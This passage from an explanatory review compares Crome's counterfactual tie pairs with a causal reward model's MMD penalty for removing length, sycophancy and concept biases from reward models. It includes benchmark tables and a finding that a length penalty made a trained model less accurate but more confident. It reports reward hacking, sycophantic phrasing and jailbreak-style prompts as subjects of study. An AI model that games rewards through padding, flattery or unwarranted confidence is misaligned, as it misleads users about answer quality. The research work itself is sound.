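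Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between two answers to the same question. In one variant, a language model paraphrases an answer. In another, it rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse one's style. These pairs are closer to ordinary invariance pairs, but the rewriting can change the content or fail to match it fully. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. In the preprint, the style-preserving rewrites did best on reWordBench, which tests whether irrelevant changes to the text alter the reward model's choice. This suggests that ties under the original question teach some invariance that ties under an unrelated question don't.

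### What Crome improved

The main comparison is with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions without targeting particular attributes. All three start from Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model. They read both answers together and predict which is better, except in the second row, where they score each answer separately.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
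|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, answers scored separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench 2, a newer version | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions only | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics only | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |

The third row is the most direct evidence on length. When the correct answer is much shorter, the ordinary model's accuracy is 18 points lower and Crome's is 5 points lower. But a reward model that preferred short answers would also do well on this test, and Crome's training sometimes rewards conciseness explicitly. A matching set in which the correct answer is longer would show whether the bias has disappeared or reversed. Reversal is plausible, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some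 leading reward models now penalise verbosity.

On reWordBench, Crome improved accuracy on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The average gain across all 23 was 9.1 points, and the median was 5.6. About three-fifths of the total gain came from three kinds of jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to make a harmful answer seem acceptable. Accuracy fell by 31 points when the losing piece of code was appended to the winning one and vice versa.

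Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome's gains over RRM were similar when they gave RRM 25% or 50% more data to match the cost of Crome's rewriting, so data volume alone doesn't explain the results. RewardBench accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced the question-specific attributes with five fixed ones that are usually spurious, such as emoji and length.

They also used each reward model to label answers for direct preference optimisation, then compared the resulting language models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to everyday requests. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, Crome's win rate was 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. Without the correction, RRM was slightly ahead, with 79.6% to Crome's 78.5%. The language model trained with Crome gave answers only 4% shorter than the one trained with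 the ordinary reward model.

### The same invariance without pairs

Wang and colleagues also aim for counterfactual invariance, as Veitch and colleagues defined it. They avoid matched pairs because it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. Their causal reward model instead sorts the existing answers into $M$ bins, for example by length, and penalises differences between the score distributions $P_m(r)$ in the bins:

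$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the squared difference between two distributions in the average of a smooth function, where the function is the one in a given family that makes the difference largest. An overall version of the penalty compares all the answers in each bin. A conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected only with rejected.

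The tests covered four biases. For length, both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and larger values of $\lambda$ moved shorter answers up the ranking. The table shows results for the other three, measured on language models trained with each reward model.

| Measure | Ordinary | Overall penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: questions where all 50 sampled answers said "Yes, you are right." | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
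| Concept bias: shift towards "positive" when a Yelp review mentions price | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention a biased concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Discrimination: average effect of gender, race and age on decisions | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The sycophancy result is weaker than the 19.8% figure suggests. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, that figure would mean that about 97% of individual answers still contained it. The chance presumably varies between questions, so the true share could be much lower, but we can't determine it from this measure. The user's suggestion in these prompts is also correct, so the test measures a tendency to use a phrase, not a tendency to agree with errors.

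The conditional version's advantage on this test makes sense because Wang and colleagues added the phrase to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score answers with the phrase higher on average. Only a comparison within each label avoids penalising that difference, as with the shape rule on ColoredMNIST. But on film reviews, the conditional version lowered accuracy by 16 points, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

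### Generated pairs or a distributional penalty

The distributional penalty takes much less computation because it needs only a way to measure the attribute, such as counting words. Crome initially generates about ten rewrites for every original preference pair, or some 600,000 for UltraFeedback. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the computation this takes, and also that a rewrite may change more than the intended attribute. However, Wang and colleagues' penalty requires the developer to name the spurious attribute in advance. With Crome, the developer has to trust a language model to name the attributes that matter, and the edited pairs won't teach the reward model anything about an attribute that the language model leaves out.

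The penalty also gives a weaker guarantee because it only compares groups of answers, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example using a different method, which removes the average trend of scores with length after training. Over all answers to the AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three the correlation was stronger than before the correction, a bias that the pooled figure did not reveal.

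Comparing answers to the same question exposes this kind of failure, so matched pairs are valuable for testing even if they are too expensive for training. Mathematics is a convenient source of pairs because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. *One Bias After Another* uses padded correct answers averaging 477 words. It is less clear which method to choose for training, because Srivastava and colleagues' main baselines don't include the causal reward model, and the two papers use different base models and tests.

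### When length and format help the reader

A tie label can be too strict. A beginner may learn more from the longer of two explanations that contain the same facts, and a comparison of six phones is easier to read as a table. If a developer labels such answers a tie, the reward model learns to disregard a difference that readers rightly value. Lamparth and colleagues call it overcorrection when removing a partly informative feature lowers the true quality of the answers.

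Ties under an unrelated question mostly avoid this problem, because a table about phones doesn't help someone who asked about serial cables. Crome also determines what should matter separately for each question. In the global-warming example, format matters because the user asked for a table. Crome's low score on precise instructions may still reflect overcorrection, since instructions often concern surface features such as length and layout, but Srivastava and colleagues don't establish the cause.

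*One Bias After Another* sets a narrower target than ignoring length everywhere. With correctness held fixed, length should make no difference to the score, so that padding can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. This suits mathematics, where correctness matters most. For open-ended questions, a developer could replace the tie with a measured preference. If a fraction $q$ of readers prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers, the loss

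$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A tie is the special case $q = 0.5$. With $q = 0.6$, the longer answer would earn an extra 0.41. The readers would have to judge usefulness carefully, though, or the label would restore the bias that the pair was meant to remove.

### Biases that move elsewhere

Reducing a model's reliance on one attribute can also increase its reliance on another, as it did with hair length in portraits and with the objects in UrbanCars. Lamparth and colleagues showed this in a language model by training Llama 3.2 3B with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the length penalty, the same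 training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. One plausible reason is that hedging takes words, so penalizing length also discourages caveats.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. The same corrected reward model can lead to either outcome, depending on which language model it trains. This limits what newer benchmarks can show, including those in *BiasReducer* (2026). Its benchmarks cover seven superficial biases, including assertiveness and sycophancy, and add 1,000 pairs of real answers where people's preferences conflict with length or heavy formatting.

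Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a corrected reward model to select answers from at least two language models, or to train those models, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Crome's ties vary many attributes at once, which may make substitution less likely than with a length penalty. The AlpacaEval comparison doesn't show whether it does, because it reports win rates and length but not changes in the trained model's confidence or sycophancy.
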